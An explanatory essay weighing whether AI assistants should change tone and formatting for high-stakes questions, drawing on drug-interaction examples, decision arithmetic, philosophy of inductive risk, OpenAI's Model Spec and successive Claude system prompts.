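# Should an AI assistant's tone and formatting change with the stakes of the question?

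## What tone, formatting and stakes mean

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The tone of its answers may be warm or curt, sure or tentative, and their formatting may range from a plain paragraph to a page of headings and bullets. Companies that build assistants can adjust both, and they have to decide whether either should change when a wrong answer could do serious harm.

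Suppose two people ask an assistant whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. The first is a healthy adult. According to *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)*, a guide from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), most adults can take the drug, and it helps with headaches. The usual dose is one or two 200 mg tablets up to three times a day, at least four hours apart, with no more than six tablets in 24 hours. The second person takes an anticoagulant, a medicine that makes blood less likely to clot. The NHS recommends paracetamol instead for people on anticoagulants, and advises them to speak to a doctor, clinic or pharmacist before taking any other medicine.

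The two answers differ in content, meaning what they claim and recommend, and nobody disputes that an assistant should change the content here. Style is what can still vary once the content is fixed. For example, the second answer could be reduced to "Take paracetamol instead, because ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely with your medicine." An assistant might add some sympathy for the headache before that sentence, or phrase it as stiffly as a package leaflet. Those are changes of tone, which is how warm, formal, confident or tentative the wording is. Putting the sentence in bold under the heading "Warning" would change the formatting, which is the visible structure of an answer, including headings, bullets, bold text and tables.

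Tone and content overlap in hedging, which is wording that marks a claim as less than certain. "Ibuprofen may not be ideal for you" is gentler than "Do not take ibuprofen", but it is also a weaker claim. Evidence about warmth, evidence about layout and evidence about expressed uncertainty should therefore be treated separately. A finding that readers trust bulleted answers more than plain ones, for example, would not show how they respond to "I'm not sure".

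One study suggests that ordinary readers can tell form from meaning when asked, though form still affects their overall impression. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated the overall similarity of 90 pairs of AI answers. A day later, they rated the same pairs separately for similarity in what the answers said and how they were written. The overall ratings were more closely associated with meaning (a partial correlation of 0.71), but form still had a weaker association (0.33) after the researchers controlled for meaning. The raters also agreed with one another more about form than about meaning. Because the study measured only similarity, it doesn't show whether form affects trust.

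### Stakes and uncertainty

Stakes are the harm that follows if the reader acts on a wrong answer. They depend on how severe the harm is, whether anyone can undo it, and how directly the reader will act on the answer.

Two studies help quantify the severity of the risk in the ibuprofen question. Penner, Gavan and colleagues (2022), in *Does coprescribing nonsteroidal anti‐inflammatory drugs and oral anticoagulants increase the risk…*, used English health records to match 3,177 patients who received both an anticoagulant and a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), the class that includes ibuprofen, with 3,177 similar patients who received the anticoagulant alone. Major bleeding occurred at a rate of about 45 cases per 1,000 person-years while patients had an NSAID prescription, against 17 without one. These rates describe prescribed courses of treatment and are of little use for estimating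 the risk from a single tablet. They also combine all NSAIDs, which differ in bleeding risk. According to the summary in Epocrates' *NSAIDs double bleeding risk in VTE patients on anticoagulants* (2024), *Bleeding risk using non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs with anticoagulants after venous thromboembolism* (2024) studied a Danish cohort of 51,794 patients and found that ibuprofen was associated with a 1.79-fold rate of bleeding and naproxen with a 4.10-fold rate.

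The two askers differ even more in whether a mistake can be undone. If an assistant wrongly tells the healthy adult to avoid ibuprofen, that person takes paracetamol or puts up with a headache for an afternoon. If it wrongly tells the other person to take it, they could have a bleed in the stomach or the brain, and some of that damage is permanent.

Directness concerns what happens between the assistant's answer and someone acting on it. Shops sell ibuprofen without a prescription, so a reader may take it without speaking to anyone. The assistant also can't count on the reader to catch its mistake. *Shared Decision-Making for Drug-Drug Interactions*, a study of advice for people on warfarin, a common anticoagulant, notes that patients' knowledge of the adverse effects of NSAIDs such as ibuprofen is incomplete. A hospital pharmacist who asks an assistant the same question will probably check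 the reply against a reference before anyone takes the drug, so the stakes of that answer are lower even though the possible bleed is just as bad.

The stakes therefore depend on both the question and the person asking it. "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" has higher stakes when the person takes a blood thinner, but the wording is the same, so an assistant that hasn't been told about the blood thinner has little way of knowing.

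Uncertainty is a different quantity: the chance that the answer is wrong. A rough formula keeps the two apart. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is wrong, *a* the probability that the reader acts on it unchecked, and *H* the harm if a wrong answer is acted on, with irreversible harm weighted more heavily. Then

expected harm = *p* × *a* × *H*

Stakes depend on *a* and *H*, while uncertainty depends on *p*, so the two can vary independently. The advice against combining ibuprofen with warfarin is well established, so *p* is small, but *H* is large. If someone asks which of two films a stranger would enjoy more, *p* may be close to one half, but *H* is close to zero. Stakes and uncertainty are both high when someone asks whether an ambiguous chest pain needs an ambulance, because a typed description is rarely enough to settle the question.

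Advice can be firm when the harm it warns about is unlikely. Even at the higher rate in the English data, most patients would get through a year on both drugs without a major bleed, yet the recommendation to avoid the combination is firm. An assistant that signalled high stakes by hedging ("ibuprofen might be a problem, though it's hard to say") would understate how much is known, and the reader who most needs a clear instruction would not get one.

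### When more trust is a good thing

Perceived credibility is how believable a reader finds an answer, whether or not it is right. It may come partly from processing fluency, the ease with which a reader takes in a text, which can make the text's claims seem truer. But a tidy, readable answer can still be wrong, for example if it recommends ibuprofen to a patient taking warfarin.

Calibration is how closely the confidence an assistant's answers convey matches how often such answers are right. If an assistant says "I'm about 90% sure" a thousand times and is right about nine hundred times, its stated confidence is well calibrated. Calibration does not depend on how readers respond, so they may ignore a well-calibrated assistant's hedges or fully believe a badly calibrated one.

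Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer. The opposite failure, rejecting a correct answer, also matters because the warfarin patient who dismisses a correct warning is in as much danger as the one who believes a false reassurance.

Some arithmetic shows why a rise in trust cannot count as an improvement by itself. Imagine an assistant whose answers are right 90 times in 100, and a new style that raises the share of answers readers accept from 70% to 80%, with right and wrong answers affected equally. Over 100 answers, readers now accept nine more right ones and one more wrong one. Let *b* be the benefit of accepting a right answer and *h* the cost of accepting a wrong one, each compared with ignoring the answer. The new style pays only if 9*b* is greater than *h*. For any error rate *p*, the condition is

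*h* / *b* < (1 − *p*) / *p*

With film recommendations, a bad pick does about as much harm as a good one does good, so the extra trust is welcome. With drug interactions, accepting one wrong answer may do far more harm than accepting nine right ones does good. A more accurate assistant can use a trust-raising style at higher stakes, since at an error rate of 1% the threshold rises from 9 to 99. But the threshold applies only to a style that raises acceptance of right and wrong answers equally. A style that made readers accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones would help at any level of stakes. That effect is worth looking for in experiments, though measuring trust alone will not find it.

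### Where an assistant's default style comes from

AI assistants have habits of style before anyone considers the stakes of a question. They run on language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Much of that text contains markdown, a plain-text code that uses hash signs for headings and asterisks for bold type. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) traces the formatting habit to heavily used training material from GitHub and Stack Overflow, where programmers write in markdown. The share of markdown in training text is not public, so the size of its influence can only be inferred. In a small test that supports the idea, Freeburg had the untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B write ten essays and counted 28 markdown features in about 8,200 words.

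Developers then tune the raw model, usually on example answers first and human preferences afterwards. In preference training, people compare answers, and the model shifts towards the kind they choose. If the raters like headings and bullets, as some voting data suggest, the model learns to use them. Tuning can also reduce formatting. The finished version of the same Llama model used only five markdown features in about 9,200 words. Qiu and colleagues followed two openly documented models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through successive stages of training and found that many of their distinctive habits had already become pronounced during training on example answers, before preference training. Later training widened the gap between the two models' use of headings but narrowed the gap in how densely they used lists.

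The last influence is the system prompt, the instructions a company gives its model before each conversation. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares two versions of the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Fable model and quotes an instruction to use "the minimum formatting needed for clarity". Anthropic also lets users record their own preferences on tone and formatting.

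These influences add up differently from one model to the next. Qiu and colleagues asked 18 models, most of them small, 279 open-ended questions and collected at least 30 answers per model to each question. Two answers to the same question differed in whether they used a heading 8% of the time when they came from the same model and 40% of the time when they came from different models, close to the 51% for answers picked at random across all models and questions. For lists, the figures were 7% within a model, 16% between models and 37% at random. So the question seems to determine much of whether a list appears, while the use of a heading depends heavily on the model. Stock openings such as "Great question", a habit of tone, also depended heavily on the model, differing 7% of the time within a model and 32% between models.

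A chatbot can often be identified by its formatting alone. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) took answers from five 2024 chatbots and replaced all the ordinary text with "xxx", leaving only the formatting marks. A classifier identified the right chatbot from these masked answers 73.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

A reader who moves between assistants cannot take a bold heading as a sign of danger, because some models use them routinely. Even a reader who stays with one company's models will see the formatting change from one version to the next. When Freeburg asked for 1,000-word essays without mentioning layout, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 6.27 markdown features per 1,000 words and its successor GPT-5.4 used none. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 used 6.15 and the later Claude Opus 4.6 used 0.96.

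The habits are also easy to override. When Freeburg repeated the request with an added instruction to write only in flowing prose, eleven of the twelve models dropped headings, bullets and bold text entirely, and the twelfth, Claude Haiku 3.5, dropped nearly all of them. Developers can therefore choose an assistant's formatting and, in principle, vary it with the question.

There are two positions on whether an assistant's style should change with the stakes. One is that an assistant should have a high-stakes style, a distinct way of writing that it uses only when it judges the stakes to be high, so that readers notice when an answer calls for more care. The other is that an assistant should keep a constant style, writing in the same plain way whatever the stakes, and state any danger in the content of the answer, so that readers judge the claim by what it says rather than how it is presented.

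## The case for changing style when stakes are high

Checking an assistant's answers takes time and sometimes money, so people have to decide which ones to check. Supporters of changing style when stakes are high argue that an answer's tone and formatting influence this decision, and that a wrong decision does far more harm on some questions than on others.

### When checking an answer pays

As before, *p* is the chance that an answer is wrong. Let *L* be the loss if the reader acts on a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of checking. A reader who acts without checking faces an expected loss of *pL*. Assume for now that checking always finds the error, and that finding it prevents the whole loss. A reader who checks then pays *c* and nothing else, so checking pays when

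*pL* > *c*

Suppose an assistant gets 5% of practical questions wrong, and that looking something up on an official website takes $5 worth of the reader's time. One person asks whether a $20 charger will fit an old laptop. The expected loss from a wrong answer is 5% of $20, or $1, so a $5 check isn't worth making. Another person asks whether their passport is valid for a nonrefundable $2,000 trip. The expected loss is now $100, so the check is well worth making.

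Now suppose the answers have neat headings and an assured tone. The assistant still gets 5% of them wrong, but the chance of error feels like 0.2% to the reader. The table also includes a third, more expensive trip.

| Loss if wrong | Real expected loss | Expected loss as it feels | What the reader does | Cost of the misjudgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1 | $0.04 | Skips the check | None |
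| $2,000 | $100 | $4 | Skips the check | $95 |
| $10,000 | $500 | $20 | Checks | None |

The person with the charger was right to skip the check anyway, so the false impression did no harm. The person with the $2,000 trip expects to lose only $4 on average by skipping a $5 check, so they skip it and end up $95 worse off on average. The main argument for a high-stakes style is that polish that is harmless when little is at stake can be costly when more is.

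The third row supports the argument less well. Someone with $10,000 at risk checks even though the answer feels safe, because it is worth $5 to remove even a very small chance of losing $10,000. With these numbers, polish does damage only when the loss is between $100 (*c* divided by the real error rate) and $2,500 (*c* divided by the felt one). But checking often costs more when more is at stake. If the only useful check is a $200 appointment with a lawyer, the range is $4,000 to $100,000. Readers may also underestimate *L*. A patient who has never heard that ibuprofen is dangerous with an anticoagulant will treat the question like the one about the charger, and a style that signalled danger could correct that mistake even if the patient's estimate of *p* was accurate.

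Writing cautiously all the time would lead readers to make needless checks. Suppose anxious wording makes the chance of error feel like 0.3. The person with the charger would then expect to lose $6 and spend $5 on a check that saves $1, wasting $4. Over 99 questions like that one and a single question about a $2,000 trip, the anxious style would cost readers $396 in needless checks, while the polished style would cost them $95 on the trip. An assistant that was polished about chargers and cautious about passports would avoid both losses.

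A style that made the chance of error feel like its true value, 0.05, would do the same. Readers would then make the right decision at both levels of stakes, and the assistant would have no reason to vary its writing. The argument therefore also needs the premise that conveying the error rate accurately has a drawback. It probably has a small one, since caveats take time to read. If each takes ten cents' worth of attention, putting one on all 100 answers costs $10, while putting one on only the passport answer costs ten cents. The 99 caveats on the charger answers have no benefit, because no statement about a 5% error rate would make a sensible person check those answers.

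Reserving caveats for high-stakes questions saves only $9.90, compared with the $95 that a missing caveat can cost, and only if the assistant can tell the two kinds of question apart. The better reason for reserving caveats is that readers may stop noticing them. Someone who has skipped 99 caveats about chargers may skip the hundredth as well, and then the constant style costs $105 ($10 of reading time plus the $95 loss). How quickly readers tune out repeated warnings is an empirical question, as is whether polish makes errors seem less likely at all, which is assumed here. The figure of 0.002 is only an illustration.

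Checking doesn't always find the error. If a check catches a fraction *d* of errors, it is worth doing when *dpL* > *c*. For the $2,000 trip, even a check that catches one error in ten is worth $10, twice what it costs. At a loss of $200, where the real expected loss is $10, the check has to catch more than half of all errors. A second chatbot trained on much the same text may repeat the first one's mistake, so *d* could be low for a reader who relies on one. The government's passport page should catch many more errors. A high-stakes answer is therefore more useful if it names a good place to check than if it vaguely tells the reader to "verify important information", which does little to raise *d*.

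### How much evidence an assertion needs

While the model above is about readers, an older argument in the philosophy of science reaches a related conclusion about whoever makes the claim. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. He argued that the strength required depends on how serious a mistake would be. He compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. It would be reasonable to accept the claim about the buckles on much weaker evidence, because a defective buckle would not kill anyone. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis, or rejecting a true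 one, inductive risk.

The threshold follows from the same comparison of benefit and harm that decided when extra trust pays. If *q* is the probability that a claim is true, *b* the benefit of asserting a true claim and *h* the harm of asserting a false one, the assertion is worth making when

*q* > *h* / (*b* + *h*)

If the harm is 19 times the benefit, for example, the speaker needs to be more than 95% sure.

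Suppose an assistant is 95% sure that the charger fits and equally sure that the passport is valid. It can reasonably write "Yes, it fits" about the charger. But "Yes, your passport is valid" may not be reasonable if a false assurance would do more than 19 times as much harm as a true one does good. Because the stakes are higher, the assistant should then write something weaker, such as "Your passport is probably valid, but confirm it on the government's website before you travel."

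The argument from inductive risk supports blunt warnings and careful reassurance, not general hedging when the stakes are high. If an assistant wrongly tells a patient on warfarin to avoid ibuprofen, the patient takes paracetamol and loses very little, so a flat warning needs only moderate evidence. Telling the patient that ibuprofen is fine with warfarin needs very strong evidence. The argument concerns how strongly someone may state a claim, which belongs to tone and partly to content. It does not apply to headings, bullets or bold type.

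The main objection, made by another American philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), is that advisers should not accept hypotheses at all. Jeffrey considered the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs more assurance than a vet about to inoculate a monkey, so no single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis can suit both. He concluded that the scientist should report how probable the hypothesis is and leave the doctor and the vet to weigh the consequences. On this view, an assistant should write "about 95% likely" for both the charger and the passport, and let each reader supply the value of *L*.

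Rudner had anticipated the objection. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability has also accepted a hypothesis about what that probability is, and has to decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is good enough. This doesn't seem to follow, because, as Jeffrey pointed out, someone can be 95% confident of something without first accepting a theory about their own confidence.

Heather Douglas, who revived the debate in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), replies more persuasively that scientists make choices that carry inductive risk long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists classified slides of rat liver, some of them ambiguous, and disagreed about how many tumours the same slides showed. Counting the doubtful cases as tumours risks overregulation,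 while leaving them out risks harm to the public. The final probability depends on those decisions, whoever goes on to use it. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012), by Katie Steele, adds that advisers usually have to translate their beliefs into a limited set of standard terms, such as "likely" and "very likely". When a belief falls between two terms, they have to choose which way to err, and the consequences of error bear on that choice.

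When an assistant doesn't know the reader's stakes, Jeffrey's approach of simply reporting a probability works well enough if the question is narrow and the reader can use a number. Most answers don't meet those conditions. Advice about a foreign trip may contain thirty claims, about visas, vaccinations, plugs, tipping and the weather, each with its own chance of being wrong. Nobody would read thirty probabilities, so the assistant has to pick the two or three uncertainties worth mentioning, and it probably can't choose sensibly without considering which errors would hurt the reader.

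Douglas also limited the role of stakes, arguing in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not take the place of evidence. An assistant that is 95% sure may decline to assert something flatly because an error would do serious harm, but it may not claim to be only 60% sure in order to frighten the reader into checking. That would damage its calibration, and readers who noticed would have reason to discount its later warnings.

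### What OpenAI's Model Spec asks for

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. In the latest edition, dated 29 October 2026, OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). The Spec still shows how one large developer thinks an assistant should handle uncertainty, and its guidance on uncertainty differs from its guidance on formatting.

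The February 2025 edition came close to Rudner's position. Its rule of thumb was that the assistant should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does, and it called for more caution where a wrong answer could have financial, legal or safety consequences. The checking model leads to much the same rule, because a caveat about the passport, unlike one about the charger, can change what the user does and save the trip.

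That guidance ranked low in the Spec's order of priority, however. OpenAI gives each instruction a level of authority, and guidelines have the lowest. Under the October 2025 edition, a model may set a guideline aside because of context alone (OpenAI, 2025). For example, a user who asks it to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. Only an explicit instruction can override rules at the next level up, the user level. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Mowshowitz, lists the rules from the February 2025 edition, with "Express uncertainty" among the guidelines and "Do not lie" at user level. An assistant could therefore take a user's brisk manner as a reason to leave out a hedge, but not to say something false. The same list puts a rule on one kind of consequential advice, "Provide information without giving regulated advice", at the developer level, where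 users could not override it.

The October 2025 edition gives wrong medication doses as an example of an error that could do harm. OpenAI's suggestions for reducing the impact of such errors include expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions, but not changing the formatting.

The latest edition of OpenAI's Model Spec is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. Stakes come under harm minimisation, which includes taking account of the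 foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care, which includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected.

OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec "retires most detailed style guidance", according to the release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Newsroom America and KIberblick both report that style is now supposed to adapt to what people prefer. But OpenAI's idea of style went well beyond formatting. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the new text with the old, complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that the cuts removed sections telling the model to "love humanity" and "be curious", which he argues were never matters of style.

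The new passage closest to consequential advice is about users who may not have thought a decision through. In this passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells the model to look beyond the user's immediate wishes and consider whether new facts, "overlooked consequences" or more time to think might change the user's mind. For example, someone might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise the point, but the decision remains the user's. By the same reasoning, an assistant should mention the risk that a passport is invalid even if the traveller asked only about luggage. The passage covers what to bring up but leaves open whether the warning should be in bold, in a stiffer tone or in an ordinary sentence.

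OpenAI therefore gives only partial support to a high-stakes style. It wants the model to be honest about uncertainty and alert to consequences, which will make some high-stakes answers read differently. But it ties tone and formatting to the user's taste, which may not suit the stakes. Someone who likes short, confident, neatly formatted answers would get them about passports as well as chargers, and may be the kind of reader to whom a 5% chance of error feels like 0.2%. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published seven months before the latest edition, says that tone and style may follow implicit cues, but truthfulness and objectivity shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". A supporter of the high-stakes style would want similar protection for the prominence of a serious warning, since a truthful answer can still leave the main danger until its last line.

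OpenAI has also made some changes to ChatGPT's style that depend on stakes and some that don't appear to. Its *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update that cut "unnecessary" caveats and a May update that produced fewer bullet-heavy answers, and neither note ties the change to stakes. In October 2025, however, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant, then one of ChatGPT's main models, to recognise signs of acute distress, calm the conversation and direct people to crisis services where appropriate, in language that feels "supportive and grounding". That update does adapt style to high stakes, but only for one kind of emergency, in which the user's own messages often reveal what is at stake.

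## The case for one plain style at all stakes

An assistant would have little reason to vary its style if its answers always conveyed their true chance of error, as the arithmetic about chargers and passports showed. Defenders of a constant style want assistants to convey that chance in every answer.

An assistant with one constant style can still express different levels of confidence. It hedges only according to how likely it is to be wrong, so "probably" expresses the same degree of doubt in an answer about a passport as in one about a charger. It would warn about taking ibuprofen with warfarin in the same tone and layout it uses to answer a question about films.

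### Letting readers weigh their own losses

Two people ask an assistant whether a museum opens on Mondays. One lives nearby and would waste a ten-minute walk if it were closed. The other is flying in for the day to see one painting, but hasn't told the assistant. If the assistant tells both that it is about 95% sure the museum opens, each has what they need, because each knows how much a wasted trip would matter. Jeffrey proposed this division of labour for scientists and the people they advise.

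Assistants are learning more about their users' circumstances, but large gaps remain. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a US trial that began in November lets paying subscribers link their bank, loan and investment accounts to Claude. An assistant may be able to tell from account balances whether someone can afford to lose $2,000, but not that the trip is for a funeral. Claude's memory of past chats also leaves out topics such as health unless the user changes a setting, so someone who mentioned warfarin in spring may have to mention it again in autumn.

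A constant style also lets readers learn what an assistant's words mean. Someone who has asked about dozens of chargers and recipes has some idea how often "probably" turns out wrong. Rudner's approach interferes with that learning, because an assistant that is 95% sure of two claims says "yes" about the charger and "probably" about the passport. Suppose the reader has learned from everyday questions that "probably" means about 80%. They will put the chance of an invalid passport at 20% and the expected loss on a $2,000 trip at $400, when it is really $100. If the only useful check is a $200 appointment, they will pay for it and end up $100 worse off on average, because they adjusted for stakes that the assistant's wording had already taken into account.

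Assistants are not well calibrated in practice, but the constant style can tolerate moderate errors. If answers convey a 2% chance of error when the real figure is 5%, and a check costs $5, the only readers misled are those with between $100 and $250 to lose. They skip a check worth making, which costs each of them at most $7.50 on average.

Uneven errors are a bigger problem. If an assistant gives 80 answers about chargers with a 1% error rate and 20 about visas with a 21% error rate, its overall error rate is 5%. If it conveyed a 5% chance of error in every answer, it would look well calibrated but badly mislead people about visas. Supporters of the high-stakes style and defenders of the constant style would both make the visa answers more cautious, but the defenders would do so because those answers are wrong more often. The two sides disagree only about answers that are both reliable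 and consequential, such as the advice on warfarin.

The other reply is that many readers don't know what is at stake for them, like the warfarin patient who has never heard of the risk from ibuprofen. A defender of the constant style would say that this patient needs a sentence about bleeding, which a grave tone cannot replace. That seems right, but the assistant still has to think about the stakes, even if it doesn't adjust its style to them. No answer can list every danger, so it has to judge which harms are serious enough to mention.

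### Mistaking importance for doubt

Readers may mistake a grave tone for an unsure one. Suppose a carbon monoxide alarm is sounding in someone's flat, but they feel well and ask an assistant whether the battery is low. They should clearly get out and call for help. An assistant trying to sound serious might write, "This could potentially be a very dangerous situation, and I would strongly encourage you to consider contacting a professional." It hedges because a mistake could be fatal, but the reader takes "could potentially" and "consider" to mean that the assistant doesn't know, and changes the battery before leaving.

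The plain version is "Go outside now and call the fire service. You can feel well and still be breathing in carbon monoxide." It is shorter, and nobody would take it for a guess.

Readers may also mistake an assistant's uncertainty for a sign that the matter is serious. Suppose a tenant uploads part of a lease and asks whether they can keep a cat, but the page about pets is missing. If the assistant answers solemnly that the matter "requires careful legal consideration", the tenant may conclude that they are in trouble with the landlord. If it said "I can't tell, because the page about pets is missing", the tenant would look for the page.

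Supporters of a high-stakes style can fairly reply that hesitant wording caused the problem in the first case. A bold "Danger" heading followed by an order to leave would have worked as well as the plain version, and perhaps better for someone skimming on a phone. The argument is therefore strong against solemn, hedged prose but much weaker against a prominent warning.

A firm tone can also mislead when the stakes and the uncertainty are both high. Someone with ambiguous chest pain who reads "Call an ambulance immediately" in bold may believe that the assistant has diagnosed a heart attack. "I can't tell whether this is your heart, so call an ambulance now" gives the same instruction and admits the doubt, so it needs no special tone.

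### What an unmarked answer implies

If an assistant puts its serious answers in a special style, readers will learn to treat the rest as safe. They will usually be right, but some dangerous answers will appear in the ordinary style because the assistant failed to recognise the stakes.

Let *r* be the share of high-stakes answers that readers check when all answers look alike. With a special style, they check a larger share *m* of the marked answers and a smaller share *u* of the unmarked ones. If the assistant recognises a fraction *s* of high-stakes questions, the special style increases checking overall only when

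*s* > (*r* − *u*) / (*m* − *u*)

Suppose readers check 40% of high-stakes answers when all answers share one style. If a special style marks the answers the assistant recognises as high-stakes, suppose they check 90% of the marked ones and 20% of the high-stakes answers left unmarked. The special style then increases checking overall if the assistant recognises more than 29% of high-stakes questions. If it recognises 80%, readers check 76% of high-stakes answers, nearly double the original share. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the implied safety of unmarked answers is a drawback to weigh against a benefit and doesn't settle the matter by itself. If readers grew used to the marking and checked only 50% of marked answers, the assistant would have to recognise more than 67% of high-stakes questions.

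The average also doesn't show that people whose high-stakes questions the assistant fails to recognise now check only 20% of the time, instead of 40%. Many of them will have given no clue to the stakes, like the warfarin patient who mentions only a headache. Some won't have mentioned their other medicine because they didn't know it mattered, and they were already the least likely to check.

Even with a constant style, if an assistant usually mentions serious dangers, readers will take an answer that mentions none as a sign that there are none. The effect may be weaker than with a varying style, since a reader can spot a missing red heading at a glance but has to read the text to notice a missing warning. A better remedy, available with either style, is to state what the answer assumes. For example, "Ibuprofen is fine for most adults, but not if you take a blood thinner" protects a patient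 even when the assistant doesn't know what medicines they take.

### Guessing at someone's stakes

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good without their agreement. An assistant that changes its manner based on what it thinks someone has to lose may be mildly paternalistic. A nurse who asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol might get a solemn talk about overdose. Someone who is dying and wants survival figures might get gentle phrases that make the numbers hard to find. The assistant can only guess from clues such as the subject, the spelling or an apparent age, so two people who ask the same question may get different treatment without knowing why.

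However, a change of tone takes no options away, so it is much less intrusive than refusing to answer. The objection is also weaker when the person doesn't know about the danger. Someone who doesn't know that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding hasn't chosen to take that risk, and telling them makes their choice better informed.

Defenders of the constant style can accept that and still object to the guessing. Instead of guessing, the assistant can ask "Do you take any other medicines?", which the user can answer in a few seconds. This works less well when the user is in a hurry, or when the assistant would have to ask six such questions to find the one that matters.

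### Anthropic's instructions for Claude

Anthropic's instructions for Claude combine elements of both positions. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that, for current models, the company publishes one version of the core system prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, and updates to the prompt do not apply to Claude's API. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that Fable 5.1, when he questioned it about its instructions, described further blocks for features such as memory and web search. The published text is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic wants in ordinary chats, but it does not include everything that shapes any one answer.

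Anthropic's April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, published in *System Prompts* (2026), came fairly close to requiring one style for all questions. It instructed Claude to avoid heavy formatting, write explanations in prose without lists unless the user asked for one, and keep caveats brief. But on legal and financial questions, such as whether to make a trade, Claude was to provide facts instead of confident recommendations and say that it isn't a lawyer or financial adviser. It was also to give shorter replies if a conversation felt "risky or off".

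The changes appear in three later prompts, from Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| Subject | Opus 4.7, April | Fable 5, June | Fable 5.1, September | Opus 5, 9 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | On request or where essential | On request or where essential | On request or where they help clarity | On request or where they help clarity |
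| Emotional chats | No special rule on formatting | No special rule on formatting | No formatting | No special rule on formatting |
| Caveats | Brief | No instruction on length | Brief | Brief |
| Legal and financial questions | Facts, no confident recommendations | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Risky conversations | Shorter replies | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Doses of children's medicines | No special rule | No special rule | No special rule | Use the product label, never memory |

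The looser rule on lists first appeared in the July prompt for Opus 5, but Anthropic did not apply it to every model. The 9 November revision of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), dated the same day as the latest Opus 5 text, still bars lists from ordinary explanations. The formatting rule therefore depends partly on which model the user selects.

Removing formatting does not by itself make prose plain. Breunig complains that Fable 5 and Opus 5 pack curt, list-like points into dense paragraphs, and partly blames a prompt that discouraged bullets without giving a reason. This explanation fits Fable 5 better than Opus 5, whose published prompt never had the strict rule against bullets. By 30 October, Anthropic had added an instruction for Opus 5 to write "the way a knowledgeable person would talk", with short, direct sentences in place of "compressed or clever phrasing". This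 instruction applies whatever the stakes and is close to what defenders of a constant style want.

The Fable 5.1 rule on emotional chats could conflict with a high-stakes style. Anthropic's reason for the rule is that formatting makes a conversation feel more formal and professional. A frightened parent describing a child's symptoms is having an emotional conversation with a great deal at stake, so Claude would have grounds to drop the bold warning that a supporter of the high-stakes style would want.

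Anthropic varies Claude's confidence by subject on legal and financial questions, but subject is only a rough guide to stakes. The same rule covers a $20 trade and someone's life savings. It also covers legal points on which Claude may be nearly certain, such as whether a person can safely ignore a court summons. "I'm not a lawyer" is true, but it doesn't indicate how likely the answer is to be wrong or how serious a mistake would be.

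The purpose of the instruction to give shorter replies in risky conversations is less clear. It appears among the rules on refusing requests, so Anthropic may have misuse in mind as much as danger to the user. A shorter reply gives less help to someone planning harm, but it may also leave out something a worried patient needs. Anthropic found that Opus 5's replies were longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about harm reduction (advice on making a dangerous activity less dangerous). It also found that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt than with no system prompt. Such instructions can evidently change behaviour, though that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking for shorter replies.

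Anthropic also addresses paternalism in the Fable and Opus 5 prompts, where it tells Claude to treat anyone it doesn't suspect of being a minor as "a capable adult".

### Caution outside the prose

One version of this approach keeps the prose the same at all stakes and uses other tools as safeguards. For example, the assistant could link each claim to the passage that supports it, or a second program could compare the answer with its sources. If the assistant can act on the user's behalf, the app could ask for confirmation before the assistant sends a payment.

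In the checking model, such tools make a check cheaper or more likely to catch an error. If a link to the right page cuts the cost of a check from $5 to 50 cents, the smallest potential loss that justifies checking falls from $100 to $10. The assistant doesn't have to guess anyone's stakes, because each reader can decide whether to click.

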